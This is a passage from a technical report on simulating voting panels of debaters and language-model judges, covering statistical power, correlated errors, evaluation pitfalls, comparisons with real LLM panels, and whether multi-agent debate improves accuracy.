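Even when both rules are scored on the same votes, 10,000 questions are barely enough, because the true difference between the rules is only two standard errors. An 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level requires about 19,000 questions if the rules share them, or about 122,000 per rule if each rule gets its own.

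With 1,000 shared questions, equal weights, the worse rule, would score higher in about 23% of runs. An experimenter who tried five random seeds would have a 73% chance of finding at least one that favors it. *Pitfalls and Potentials in Simulation Studies* (Pawel, Kook and Reeve, 2022) lists choosing a seed for its result and leaving out the simulation's own sampling error among the questionable practices in simulation research.

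Comparisons of language models also vary less when the models answer the same questions, which *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls a "free" reduction in variance. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, uses the example of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. Two models that solve about half of the problems must differ by 11 points to be distinguishable in an unpaired comparison, but by only 8 in a paired one. By Wang's rule of thumb, pairing roughly halves the variance for two models. For the two voting rules above, it divides the variance by more than six, because rules usually give the same answer when they receive the same votes.

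Learning the weights adds a second source of error, because a rule's score then depends on which training sample was drawn. Adding more test questions doesn't remove this error. The experimenter should therefore also repeat the training with new samples, and calculate the standard error from how much the results vary between repetitions.

A large grid also produces false alarms. If two rules are equally accurate in all 240 settings of a grid, testing at the 5% level will still show a "significant" difference in about 12 of them. To compare several systems, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) uses repeated-measures analysis of variance, which reduces to the paired test when there are only two.

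### One set of votes for every rule

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) avoids sampling error. Nine simulated agents vote yes or no, and each is normally wrong 20% of the time. On 10% of questions, a shared failure such as a bad source raises every agent's error rate to 80%. Given whether a failure occurs, the agents err independently. In this report's terms, the agents have an accuracy of 0.74 and a pairwise correlation of 0.17.

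Krishnamaneni and Kurni calculate the probability of each of the 512 possible patterns of nine votes and apply every rule to each pattern. A majority of all nine votes is wrong on 11.57% of questions, compared with 12.42% for a hierarchy in which three leads each report the majority of three votes and a supervisor takes the majority of the leads' reports.

Both rules receive the same votes, so any difference in their results comes from the 54 vote patterns on which they give different answers. In one of these patterns, two leads each have two yes votes out of three and the third has none, so the hierarchy answers yes although five of the nine agents voted no. If the leads pass on their vote counts instead of their majorities, the supervisor always recovers the majority of all nine.

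The two rules disagree on 1.8% of questions. With 10,000 sampled questions, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be 0.13 percentage points if both rules are scored on the same votes, and 0.46 if each is scored on separate votes. For a small panel and fixed rules, summing over all the vote patterns is faster than sampling and gives an exact result. Sampling is necessary for large panels of unequal debaters, and it is usually the simplest choice when the rules have to learn their weights.

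### When a rule is tested on its own assumptions

A rule derived from one model of dependence will do well on votes drawn from that model. Under the pairs-only Bahadur formula, the best rule for the standard panel follows the minority after every three-to-two split. The table shows how this rule performs on other generators with the same accuracy of 0.7 and correlation of 0.3.

| Votes drawn from | Majority | Minority after 3–2 splits |
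|---|---|---|
| Pairs-only Bahadur | 0.678 | 0.779 |
| Beta-binomial | 0.744 | 0.702 |
| Highest entropy | 0.753 | 0.704 |
| Shared draw | 0.796 | 0.672 |
| Closest to independent | 0.821 | 0.689 |

The rule wins by 10 points on the generator it was built for and loses by 4 to 13 points on the others. A paper that used only the first row could make no calculation errors and still report a large improvement.

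These five distributions differ only in the dependence among three or more debaters, so the table also shows how to test whether a result relies on it. A more gradual test mixes two distributions with the same p and ρ, since any mixture of them keeps those values. Starting from the beta-binomial, the experimenter can replace a growing share of questions with draws from the panel that has the lowest possible majority accuracy. The minority rule overtakes the majority once that share reaches about 8%, so the majority's lead is less secure than a four-point difference suggests.

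The dependent-vote simulations by Balasubramanian and colleagues have this circularity, because in each one the winning rule matches the model that produced the votes. Such simulations are a reasonable way to illustrate a theorem, but they don't show which rule to use on a panel whose dependence is unknown. Their tests on real votes, in which six language models judged relevance, toxicity and summary quality, are better evidence for that. In those tests, the class-dependent Ising rule scored 7 to 8 points higher than a weighted vote that assumes independence.

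*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) calls its simulation "a validation exercise, not empirical evidence" because the dependence is "imposed, not measured". The simulation uses numerical estimates instead of votes. Up to 32 reports derive from one noisy source, and each adds its own error. A rule that treats the reports as independent becomes far too confident. With 32 reports, its 95% intervals contain the true value only 38% of the time. A rule that accounts for the simulated dependence stays at 95%. Each setting uses 60,000 draws, so sampling error is negligible, but this precision applies only to the assumed model.

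Bara then had a small language model estimate a fictional company's revenue repeatedly from the same memo. With 32 reports, the intervals that assumed independence again did poorly, containing the true value 26% of the time. Coverage for the rule that had been perfect in the simulation also fell, to as low as 85%, because the rule assumed that the model's reading errors were independent. Those errors had a correlation of about 0.72, and allowing for it restored coverage to between 94% and 95%. Bara estimated the correlation from 100 separate calibration cases, but labels the corrected rule exploratory because the decision to test it came after the simpler rule had failed on the evaluation data.

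Separate training and test votes protect against fitting a rule to the noise in one sample, but not against tuning it to one generator, since both sets come from the same distribution. To protect against that too, the experimenter needs to choose the rule's design and parameters using some generators and test it on others.

In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods* (2022), Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues tested four published statistical methods, each on the data and competitors from a rival method's paper. Three did worse than in their own papers. One method for analyzing gene activity had ranked first in 13 of 15 settings in its own paper's simulations, but scored below every competitor in 17 of 24 settings in the rival's. The change of data mattered much more than the change of competitors. Four methods are too few to show how common this is, but the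 size of the reversal is a good reason to test a voting rule on simulated debaters from someone else's generator.

The score can also be circular if some of the rules were designed to maximize it. *Truth-Tracking Evaluation in Opinion-Based Argumentation* (Rossie, Delobelle and colleagues, 2026), which studies rules that combine votes with information about which arguments contradict each other, criticizes an earlier benchmark for this. It also objects that the benchmark's votes scatter evenly around the truth, which favors averaging, while real groups may have factions that share a wrong belief. But the paper's own benchmark draws each vote separately, so it doesn't seem to contain such factions either.

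### Why grid averages mislead

Suppose a grid contains two kinds of panel, each with its two strongest debaters either independent or correlated at 0.5. Everyone else errs independently.

| Accuracies | Correlation of the strongest two | Log-odds weights | Equal weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0 | 0.891 | 0.887 | +0.4 points |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.845 | 0.867 | −2.2 points |
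| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 | 0.927 | 0.877 | +5.0 points |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.913 | 0.870 | +4.3 points |

Log-odds weights beat equal weights by 1.9 points on average, but someone whose panel resembles the second row would lose 2.2 points by using them. If the grid had only the first two rows, equal weights would win by an average of 0.9 points.

In Krishnamaneni and Kurni's model, which of two checking policies works better also depends on how severe shared failures are. A verifier that is wrong 2% of the time can replace the majority's answer on about a quarter of questions. One policy checks close votes (five to four or six to three), and the other checks the same number of questions at random. If agents are wrong 80% of the time during a shared failure, checking close votes leaves an error rate of 7.93%, compared with 9.06% for random checks. If they are wrong 90%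 of the time, random checks do better, with an error rate of 9.41% compared with 9.98% for close-vote checks. More severe failures produce more unanimous wrong answers, which the close-vote policy never checks.

Averaged over these two settings, checking close votes beats random checks, 8.96% to 9.24%. If we add a third setting, in which agents are wrong 95% of the time during a failure, random checks win, 9.31% to 9.44%. The average therefore depends on which failures the experimenter included, and an unweighted average treats all of them as equally common.

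Few experimenters have evidence for that assumption. Morris and colleagues reviewed 100 medical statistics papers that used simulations. Of the 97 that generated data from a formula, 69 based none of the formula's parameter values on real data. An experimenter who has a particular panel in mind can count settings near its measured accuracies and correlations more heavily. Otherwise, it is more useful to report the settings at which one rule overtakes another. In the first panel, for example, equal weights overtake log-odds weights at a correlation of 0.07.

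Reversals happen with real votes too. Kohli also tried weights based on the inverse correlation matrix. These weights closed 20.6% of the gap to a hypothetical independent panel on the RewardBench dataset, but did worse than a simple majority vote on the AlphaNLI dataset.

### Ties

Four independent debaters with p = 0.7 split two to two on 26% of questions. Their majority scores 0.652 if ties count as wrong, 0.784 if ties earn half credit and 0.916 if ties count as right. With half credit, a panel of four always scores the same as a panel of three if the debaters are interchangeable, so a fourth vote helps only if the rule breaks ties better than chance.

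Giving ties half credit also avoids the extra noise of a coin flip. A common programming error is to set the right answer to +1 on every question and output +1 whenever the votes add up to zero or more, which gives every tie full credit. Drawing the right answer at random for each question prevents this.

### When one answer is more common

Suppose yes is the right answer to 80% of questions. With beta-binomial votes, the standard panel's majority still scores 0.744, which is worse than always answering yes. The best possible rule answers yes unless all five debaters vote no, and scores 0.832.

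That rule is right on 95% of the yes questions but only 36% of the no questions. If the experimenter scores the two groups separately and averages the results, the rule gets 0.655 and the majority wins with 0.744. The majority is also the best rule if a mistake on a no question counts four times as much as one on a yes question. The experimenter therefore has to choose how much each kind of mistake counts before comparing rules. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* does this for agents that approve or reject items, with a separate weight for each kind of mistake. It also estimates accuracies and correlations separately for the two kinds of item, since real models may not be equally reliable on both.

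### More than two answers

With four options, the wrong votes may all go to one tempting option or be spread evenly over the three wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy of choosing the most common answer among five debaters, with credit split equally between tied answers.

| Panel | Wrong votes gather | Wrong votes scatter |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, p = 0.7 | 0.837 | 0.910 |
| Beta-binomial, p = 0.7, ρ = 0.3 | 0.744 | 0.812 |
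| Independent, p = 0.4 | 0.317 | 0.509 |

The two columns have identical accuracies, correlations and right/wrong patterns, but in the last row voting helps in only one of them. Scattering also produces ties in odd-sized panels. In the first row, the right answer ties two to two with a wrong one on 9% of questions.

This choice also affects weighted rules. Ai and colleagues' weights for several options assume that a mistaken model is equally likely to choose each wrong option. If the wrong votes go to one option, the two-option weights are correct instead, and a model with accuracy 0.4 should get a negative weight.

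In the Colombian law test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A simulation of such a panel should therefore put most of the wrong votes on a question on the same option. To do this, its generator needs a setting, in addition to p and ρ, for the probability that two mistaken debaters choose the same wrong answer.

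## How simulated panels compare with real language models

Several studies have measured how often real models fail on the same questions. We can use these measurements to check whether a simulated panel with the same accuracy and correlation as a real panel also has the same majority accuracy, and to see which features of real panels a single ρ does not capture.

### Nine judges on four datasets

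Kohli's judges were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3. They judged 1,000 items from each of four datasets. MNLI is the sentence-pair task from the first section, and SNLI is the same task with different sentences. In AlphaNLI, the judges choose which of two hypotheses is the better explanation, and in RewardBench they choose the better of two responses.

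| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pairwise correlation | 0.391 | 0.354 | 0.328 | 0.440 |
| Effective number of voters | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 | 1.99 |
| Majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weights | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Correlation-based weights | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |
| Best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% | 95.5% |
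| Prediction for independent judges | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% | 99.5% |

On MNLI, the correlation stayed between 0.391 and 0.399 with a reworded prompt, a reversed label order or a higher temperature. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.456 and lowered majority accuracy to 69.2%.

Mistakes in the answer key can't fully explain these correlations, because RewardBench has fixed right answers and its correlation is the highest of the four datasets. Such mistakes may matter on the other three, whose keys come from human annotators. Of the 51 MNLI items that every judge got wrong, 36 came from the third of items on which the annotators disagreed most.

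### Where the 94% comes from

Kohli simulated the independent panel in four steps:

1. Sort the items into three equal groups by how much the human annotators disagreed.
2. For each judge and group, count how often the judge gives each label when a particular label is right.
3. For each item, draw every judge's vote separately from these frequencies and take the most common label.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times per item and average the accuracy.

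The simulated judges have the same error rates as the real ones and the same tendencies to confuse particular labels. Their errors can coincide because some groups of items are harder, but not for any other reason. Estimating the frequencies on half of the items and simulating the other half gave almost the same gap between prediction and reality, 21.9 percentage points instead of 22.0.

According to Kohli, shared difficulty explains only 6.8% of the MNLI gap, or 13.5% with ten difficulty groups instead of three. Kohli also shuffled each judge's errors within the difficulty groups, which removes every other source of correlation. The average correlation dropped from 0.391 to 0.060.

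"Difficulty" here means human disagreement, but an item that people agree on can still be hard for models. The beta-binomial generator, which attributes all correlation to difficulty, still closely matches the panel's counts of items that every model got right and items that every model got wrong. Kohli's result therefore shows that human disagreement is a poor guide to which items are hard for models, but most of the correlation could still come from difficulty.

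The 94% also depends on how wrong votes are spread over the two wrong labels. Nine independent judges with the panel's average accuracy of 0.675 would have a majority accuracy of about 0.945 if wrong votes were scattered evenly, but only 0.868 if all wrong votes on an item went to the same label.

When the real judges are wrong, they mostly seem to choose the same wrong label. All nine gave the same label on 319 items and were right on 290 of them, so they agreed on a wrong label on 29 of the 51 items that all nine got wrong. If each had picked a wrong label at random, they would have agreed on about one in 256 of those items. Roughly six to eight points of the 22-point gap therefore come from judges choosing the same wrong label, and the rest comes from their being wrong on the same items.

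### What Kohli's test says about better rules

The accuracy weights had almost no chance of beating a majority vote, because Kohli used the accuracies as weights instead of their log-odds. On MNLI, the four most accurate judges have a total weight of 2.78 and the five least accurate have 3.30, so these weights can only break ties. MNLI had 11 ties, and the weights gained two items over the majority vote. On AlphaNLI and RewardBench, which have two options, the weighted vote scored the same as the majority vote. We can learn very little about log-odds weights from this test.

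The correlation-based weights beat the majority on three datasets but scored 2.5 points below it on AlphaNLI. The method, as Kohli describes it, uses the judges' correlations but not their accuracies, so it can give a weak judge a large weight because its errors are unusual. This is a more likely cause of the loss than overfitting, which Kohli suspects. Each set of weights came from about 800 labeled items, which should be plenty for nine judges. For normally distributed scores, the formula in the section on estimated weights puts the loss from estimating them at only about 1% in noise variance.

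A low effective number of voters doesn't limit what a voting rule can gain from differences in accuracy. Kohli writes that "no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote" from this panel, but a weighting scheme can give all the weight to the best judge. Doing so would have closed 46% of the gap to the independent panel on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench, compared with at most 11% for Dawid–Skene and the accuracy weights. Finding the best judge requires labeled items, as the accuracy weights do. Its score is slightly inflated because Kohli identified it on the same items, but luck is unlikely to explain a lead of 6.5 points on SNLI.

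When nine models had similar accuracies, as on MNLI, no tested rule beat a majority vote by more than 0.4 points.

### Can a generator predict a real majority?

Two studies of three-model panels allow a similar comparison. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) tested DeepSeek-V3, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5 nano, which the results tables call GPT-4o. The models used the same search results to answer 1,189 yes/no questions about whether events people had bet on had happened. Their error correlations were 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69. *Unanimously Bullish* recorded daily buy and sell calls by Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 US stocks from February to November 2026.

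The table compares each real panel's majority accuracy with that of simulated panels from three generators, which use the real panel's average accuracy and correlation. For MNLI, the first figure in each cell assumes that wrong votes go to the same label, and the second assumes that they split evenly between two labels.

| Panel | p | ρ | Independent | Shared draw | Beta-binomial | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
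| Kohli, MNLI | 0.675 | 0.391 | 0.868–0.945 | 0.792–0.839 | 0.709–0.770 | 0.720 |
| Kota | 0.820 | 0.599 | 0.914 | 0.858 | 0.829 | 0.829 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | 0.601 | 0.96 | 0.649 | 0.603 | 0.601 | 0.599 |

The beta-binomial model closely matches the real panels' majority accuracy. With the same accuracy and correlation, Kota's panel could have had any majority accuracy from 0.761 to 0.879, so the close match wasn't guaranteed. The stock-market panel is a weak test because its correlation is so high. The shared-draw model overestimates majority accuracy for the other two panels.

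All three comparisons use the same questions to estimate p and ρ and to measure majority accuracy. They therefore test the shape of the distribution, but they don't show that an experimenter could predict a panel's accuracy on new questions.

Kota also weighted each vote by the model's stated confidence. The weighted vote was right on 83.43% of questions, compared with 82.93% for the plain majority and 82.42% for DeepSeek, the best single model. Kota calls the weighted vote's 12-question lead over DeepSeek significant but reports no test of it. The weighted vote's smaller lead over the plain majority has a p-value of 0.07. The evidence that the plain majority beats DeepSeek is weaker still. The reported error overlaps imply that the two gave different answers on only about 44 questions, and the majority was right on about 25 of those. The 1,189 questions come from 703 separate markets, so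 they provide less evidence than 1,189 independent questions would.

Confidence was more useful for identifying which unanimous answers to trust. When all three models agreed, they were right on 97.9% of questions if their average confidence was above the median, and on 75.4% if it was lower. A simulated debater that is only right or wrong can't reproduce this difference, so the simulation would need to generate confidence too.

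### How well the Gaussian copula fits

Turkmen and colleagues checked the copula against pools of 12 or 13 language models on three datasets. MEDMCQA contains medical exam questions, MMLU covers 57 subjects, and IMDB consists of film reviews to label as positive or negative. They turned each exam question into two true/false questions, one with the right answer and one with a wrong answer. The pools included several OpenAI models, from GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5-chat, and versions of Llama, Qwen3 and Mistral Small. The pools for the two exam datasets also included Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and those for MEDMCQA and IMDB included Claude models.

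For each pair of models, they found the latent correlation that reproduces how often both are wrong. They then drew simulated errors and compared them with the real ones. Because the simulation matches each pair's joint error rate by construction, the informative comparison is how many models are wrong on the same question, which pairwise correlations don't determine. In their plots, the simulated and real distributions of this count are close on all three datasets. But they didn't measure the fit numerically, and they checked it on the same questions they used to estimate the correlations.

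*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* provides a stricter test. In it, 20 open-weight and eight commercially hosted models approved or rejected factual claims, solutions to math problems, computer programs and answers to trick questions. The study estimated accuracies and latent correlations on half of the items and predicted how committees of three to nine members would perform on the other half. The predictions covered every threshold from one approval to unanimity and several weightings of wrong approvals against wrong rejections.

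| Simulated dependence | Typical error in predicted loss | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0.840 |
| One shared correlation | 0.148 | 0.906 |
| A separate correlation for each pair | 0.088 | 0.967 |

Loss here is the share of good items rejected plus the share of bad items accepted, with the second share multiplied by its relative cost. Much of the R² of 0.84 without any correlation probably reflects large differences between thresholds and costs that any sensible model would predict, so the typical errors are more informative. A single shared correlation gives less than half the improvement that separate correlations give.

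Better predictions led to only slightly better decisions. The average loss, multiplied by 100, was 60.25 with majority voting. It fell to 52.50 when the threshold was chosen to suit the costs, assuming independence, and to 50.77 when the correlations were included. The models with and without correlations chose different thresholds in 41% of cases, so many of those differences must have had little effect on the loss.

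### Selecting a panel from real models

Turkmen and colleagues selected models one at a time, each time adding the one that contributed the most new information. They compared this method with taking the most accurate models. In both cases, they used a lookup table to combine the votes. For each pattern of votes, the table lists the answer that was more often right. They built the table from 80% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

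| Error rate | MEDMCQA | MMLU | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 17.1% | 15.1% | 3.5% |
| Most accurate models | 17.0% | 14.9% | 3.9% |
| Models chosen for information | 16.3% | 14.1% | 3.3% |
| All models, lookup table | 18.8% | 17.1% | 4.1% |
| All models, majority | 18.9% | 17.4% | 4.0% |
| All models, log-odds weights | 18.2% | 16.1% | 4.0% |

The selected panels have five members for MEDMCQA and six for the other datasets, the sizes at which the information method did best. Choosing the size from the test results slightly overstates that method's performance. On MEDMCQA, the method typically picked GPT-5-chat, GPT-4.1, Qwen3-235B, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, while four of the five most accurate models were from OpenAI.

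Part of the advantage comes from the lookup table. On MMLU, a plain majority of the six most accurate models had an error rate of 14.5%, which halves the gap to the information method. On IMDB, a majority of the three most accurate models had an error rate of 3.4%, close to the information method's 3.3%. The gain on MEDMCQA remains, since a majority of the top five also had an error rate of 17.0%. Error rates on the two exam datasets varied by about 0.8 points between runs. The 30 runs reuse the same questions, so their average is less certain than an average of 30 independent tests.

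Combining all the models' votes was less accurate than using the best model alone, whichever rule was used. With 12 models, the lookup table has to learn 4,096 patterns from only about 6,700 questions. Log-odds weights need just one number per model, and they beat the majority by 0.7 points on MEDMCQA and 1.3 on MMLU. The models' accuracies ranged from about 66% to 83% on MEDMCQA and from about 66% to 85% on MMLU, a much wider spread than Kohli's judges had on MNLI. This agrees with the simulations, in which weighting helps mainly when accuracies differ a lot.

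### Model families and unequal pairs

In Kohli's MNLI results, the correlation between pairs of judges averaged 0.391 and ranged from 0.16 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout) to 0.60 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). Model families explain little of this variation. The two OpenAI models had a correlation of 0.44, as did the two Llama models, while pairs from different companies averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. A panel of the best judge from each of the seven families was equivalent to 1.93 effective voters, fewer than the 2.09 for an average panel of seven.

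Turkmen and colleagues, by contrast, describe strong family blocks on MEDMCQA, with latent correlations of about 0.7 to 0.8 within families and 0.4 to 0.5 between them. Accuracy may partly explain the difference, because their best models mostly came from OpenAI and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that accurate models tend to share more errors. After adjusting for capability and task, *State-dependent error correlations* could not distinguish the effect of a shared family on bad items from zero. Kohli's data include only two same-family pairs, so they can't settle the question either.

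An experimenter who simulates a particular panel should measure the correlation of each pair instead of assuming that models from the same company form a correlated block. Repeated answers from one model are an exception. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* found a median latent correlation of 1.00 between such answers, and taking the majority of three reduced the loss by only 0.001.

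Unequal pairs also mean that removing a judge can raise accuracy, whereas removing a debater from a beta-binomial panel never does when p is above one half. Without Gemini 2.5 Pro, the majority accuracy of Kohli's panel on MNLI rose from 72.0% to 73.3%, and six of the nine possible removals raised it. Most of the changes were under one point, and one clear improvement among nine removals could be luck.

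### Correlation changes with the task

The correlation among the same models varies by dataset. For Kohli's nine judges, it ranged from 0.33 on AlphaNLI to 0.44 on RewardBench. The next table shows approximate values of ρ, converted from Turkmen and colleagues' average latent correlations of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.90 using each pool's average accuracy.

| Study | Task | Average ρ |
|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Four judging tasks | 0.33–0.44 |
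| Turkmen and colleagues | MEDMCQA | about 0.35 |
| Turkmen and colleagues | MMLU | about 0.38 |
| Turkmen and colleagues | IMDB | about 0.62 |
| Kota | Prediction-market questions | 0.60 |
| *Unanimously Bullish* | Stock calls | 0.96 |

The studies used different models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the task. It does suggest that the standard panel's correlation of 0.3 is slightly too low for current models. Many of the models in these studies date from 2024 and 2025. If models keep sharing more of their errors as they become more accurate, panels of newer models could be even more correlated.

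### Correlation that depends on the right answer

The stock-market panel has a correlation of 0.96 mainly because its models nearly always output "buy". When all three made a call on the same stock, all three calls were "buy" 97.0% of the time in calm markets and 95.6% after a fall. In those cases, all three models were right if the stock rose and wrong if it didn't.

Debaters who share a tendency toward one answer are correlated even if nothing else links them. Suppose yes and no are each right half the time, and each debater independently says yes to 95% of questions, whatever the right answer is. Each debater then has a 0.95 chance of being right on the yes questions and a 0.05 chance on the no questions. Across all questions, the correlation between whether one debater is right and whether another is right is 0.45²/0.25 = 0.81, although their votes are independent once we know the right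 answer. Adding a debater with the same bias would not help, so the bias itself needs to be corrected.

The 0.96 may also be unusually high because of how the study selected the calls. "Sell" made up 27.5% of all DeepSeek's calls, but it hardly ever appeared on the occasions when all three models made a call. Only 177 of these occasions were usable for computing error correlations, and many of their 20-day outcome periods overlapped.

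An experimenter can separate a shared bias from other dependence by measuring accuracy and correlation separately for each right answer. On MNLI, Kohli's judges had a correlation of 0.47 when the right label was "entailment", 0.48 for "contradiction" and about 0.34 for "neutral". *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* found average latent correlations of about 0.58 on items that should be approved and 0.60 on items that should be rejected. These averages are nearly equal, but the correlation between two particular models can differ between the two kinds of item.

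Such differences can matter a great deal in principle. Suppose half of the items deserve approval, and the standard panel's debaters are right 70% of the time on both kinds of item. Their correlation is 0.1 on good items and 0.5 on bad ones, so across all items it is exactly 0.3. With beta-binomial votes, the probability that an item is good depends on the number of approvals as follows:

| Approvals out of five | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
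|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the item is good | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.69 |

Unanimous approval is weaker evidence than four approvals and one rejection, because the debaters are much more likely to be wrong together on bad items. The best rule approves an item if at least two debaters do. It is right 77.4% of the time, compared with 75.6% for a majority vote. In a simulation with ρ = 0.3 on both kinds of item, neither effect would appear and a majority vote would look best.

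### Shared wrong answers and shared evidence

When Kohli's judges were wrong, they often chose the same wrong label, especially "contradiction". Of the 51 items that all nine judges got wrong, 26 were wrongly labeled "contradiction", although that label was correct for only 16.5% of all items.

When a question has only two possible answers, models that get it wrong always agree, so it is more useful to ask why they are wrong together. In Kota's study, all three models were wrong on about 114 questions, more than half of the 203 that the majority vote got wrong. Some of these shared errors began with the search results. For example, the models were asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host an episode of *Saturday Night Live* in its 51st season. None of the ten articles they received mentioned that he would, so all three wrongly answered no.

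In other cases, the sources contained the evidence, but all three models read it too strictly. When asked whether a budget law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid, they correctly worked out from the sources that the planned cuts would exceed that amount. They still answered no, because no source confirmed that the bill had become law.

These two kinds of failure both raise ρ but call for different remedies. Separate searches might have turned up an article about Powell, while the Medicaid question required a model that interprets missing confirmation differently. Kota's correlation of about 0.6 therefore applies to three models sharing one search, and a simulation of models that search separately probably needs a lower value.

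## What changes when debaters talk to each other

So far, every simulated panel has voted without discussion. In a real debate, a debater may correct a mistake or abandon a right answer after reading the others' responses, so its accuracy changes. Debaters who read the same messages also tend to move toward the same answer, which raises their correlation.

### A model in which debate leaves accuracy unchanged

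*Debate or Vote* represents a debater's belief as a weight for each possible answer. A debater with a weight of 1.4 on the right answer and 0.6 on the wrong one gives the right answer with probability 1.4/2 = 0.7. After each round, the debater adds 1 to an answer's weight for every debater who gave that answer, including itself. This resembles the urn in the section on generators, except that all the debaters vote before anyone adds a ball.

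Suppose N identical debaters all read one another's votes. Let a be the weight each puts on the right answer and S the total weight, so that p = a/S. On average, Np of the N votes are right, so the expected belief in the right answer after the round is

(a + Np)/(S + N) = (pS + pN)/(S + N) = p.

The belief in the right answer is a martingale, meaning that its expected next value always equals its current value. A round with unusually many right votes raises the belief and a round with unusually few lowers it, but these effects cancel on average.

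The proof requires each debater to have, on average, the same belief as the debaters whose votes it reads. Identical debaters who all read one another meet this condition. If three debaters are arranged in a line and read only their neighbors' votes, the condition can fail after one round, because the middle debater has not seen the same votes as the debaters at the ends.

The theorem is about each debater's chance of being right, not the majority's. Five independent debaters with the weights above have a majority accuracy of 0.837 on their first vote. After one round of debate, each is still right 70% of the time. But all five have added the same five votes to their weights, so their errors now have a correlation of 0.10, and majority accuracy drops to 0.792. *Debate or Vote* concludes that debate alone doesn't help, but its model implies that this panel is more accurate if it votes before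 debating.

### Voting and debate on seven benchmarks

*Debate or Vote* tested panels of five copies of a small model on arithmetic, school math, medicine, formal logic, two kinds of common-sense question, and choosing the better of two chatbot responses. In the debates shown here, every copy read all the others' responses.

| Average accuracy | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 72.0% | 62.0% |
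| Immediate majority vote | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Vote after two rounds of debate | 73.8% | 69.3% |
| Vote after five rounds of debate | 70.5% | 67.6% |

Voting immediately beat debating first for both models, and longer debates did worse than short ones. But for Qwen, most of the difference comes from 100 arithmetic questions, on which the immediate vote scored 99% and the two-round debate 76%. On the other six benchmarks, their averages are within half a percentage point.

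The average debater's accuracy changed little between rounds 1 and 5 on most benchmarks, which *Debate or Vote* presents as support for the martingale. But the largest changes came before round 1. Qwen's copies were right on 81% of the arithmetic questions when they answered alone and on only 54% in round 1, a 27-point drop that is inconsistent with a martingale. On the school math problems, their accuracy fell from 87% to 77%. The 512-token limit on responses may have caused some of the loss. *Who Convinced Whom?* found that a newer Qwen model hit this limit before giving its final answer in 28% to 50% of responses.

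The way the experimenter extracts the models' answers can reverse the result. With an older method of extracting answers, debate beat voting on the school math problems by 75.3% to 67.0%. When the models had to put their final answer in a fixed format, voting won by 94.0% to 88.7%.

### Weighting answers by confidence

In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replied with a modified model in which each debater states its confidence, and the others add that number, instead of 1, to the weight they give its answer. If right answers tend to come with higher confidence, the expected belief in the right answer rises from round to round.

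Suppose debaters are right 70% of the time, with an average confidence of 0.8 when right and 0.6 when wrong. The right answer then receives 0.7×0.8/(0.7×0.8 + 0.3×0.6) = 76% of the total confidence, which pulls beliefs upward. This works even if most debaters are wrong, since at 40% accuracy the right answer receives 47% of the confidence.

The proof isn't rigorous, because it replaces the average of a ratio with the ratio of two averages. Suppose right answers have a confidence of 0.02 or 1, equally often, and wrong answers always have 0.5. Right answers then have the higher average confidence, but for five debaters with a total starting weight of 2, the expected belief falls in the first round. The conclusion does hold under the stronger condition that, for every level of confidence, right answers are at least as likely as wrong ones to exceed it, and for some levels more likely.

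Zhu and colleagues provide evidence on whether real models meet the condition. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 50% is chance. On hard questions, the figure was 58% for Qwen2.5-7B and 64% for Llama 3.1 8B. After they trained the models to state their confidence more accurately, the figures rose to 75% and 76%, respectively.

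This is encouraging, but it doesn't quite test the theorem's assumption, because the measurement pools different questions and the theorem is about debaters answering the same question. A model that is confident on easy questions and unsure on hard ones would score well above 50%, even if its confidence on a given question had nothing to do with whether its answer was right. All the debaters would then have similar confidence on each question, so the weights would not change the result.

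The debates themselves provide better evidence. Zhu and colleagues also trained models to debate without rewarding accurate confidence. Models trained with that reward did better in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 2.0 percentage points for Qwen and 1.3 for Llama. Confidence seems less useful without such training. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, Wu, Li and Li (2025) let agents see one another's stated confidence while solving logic puzzles and found no significant effect on accuracy.

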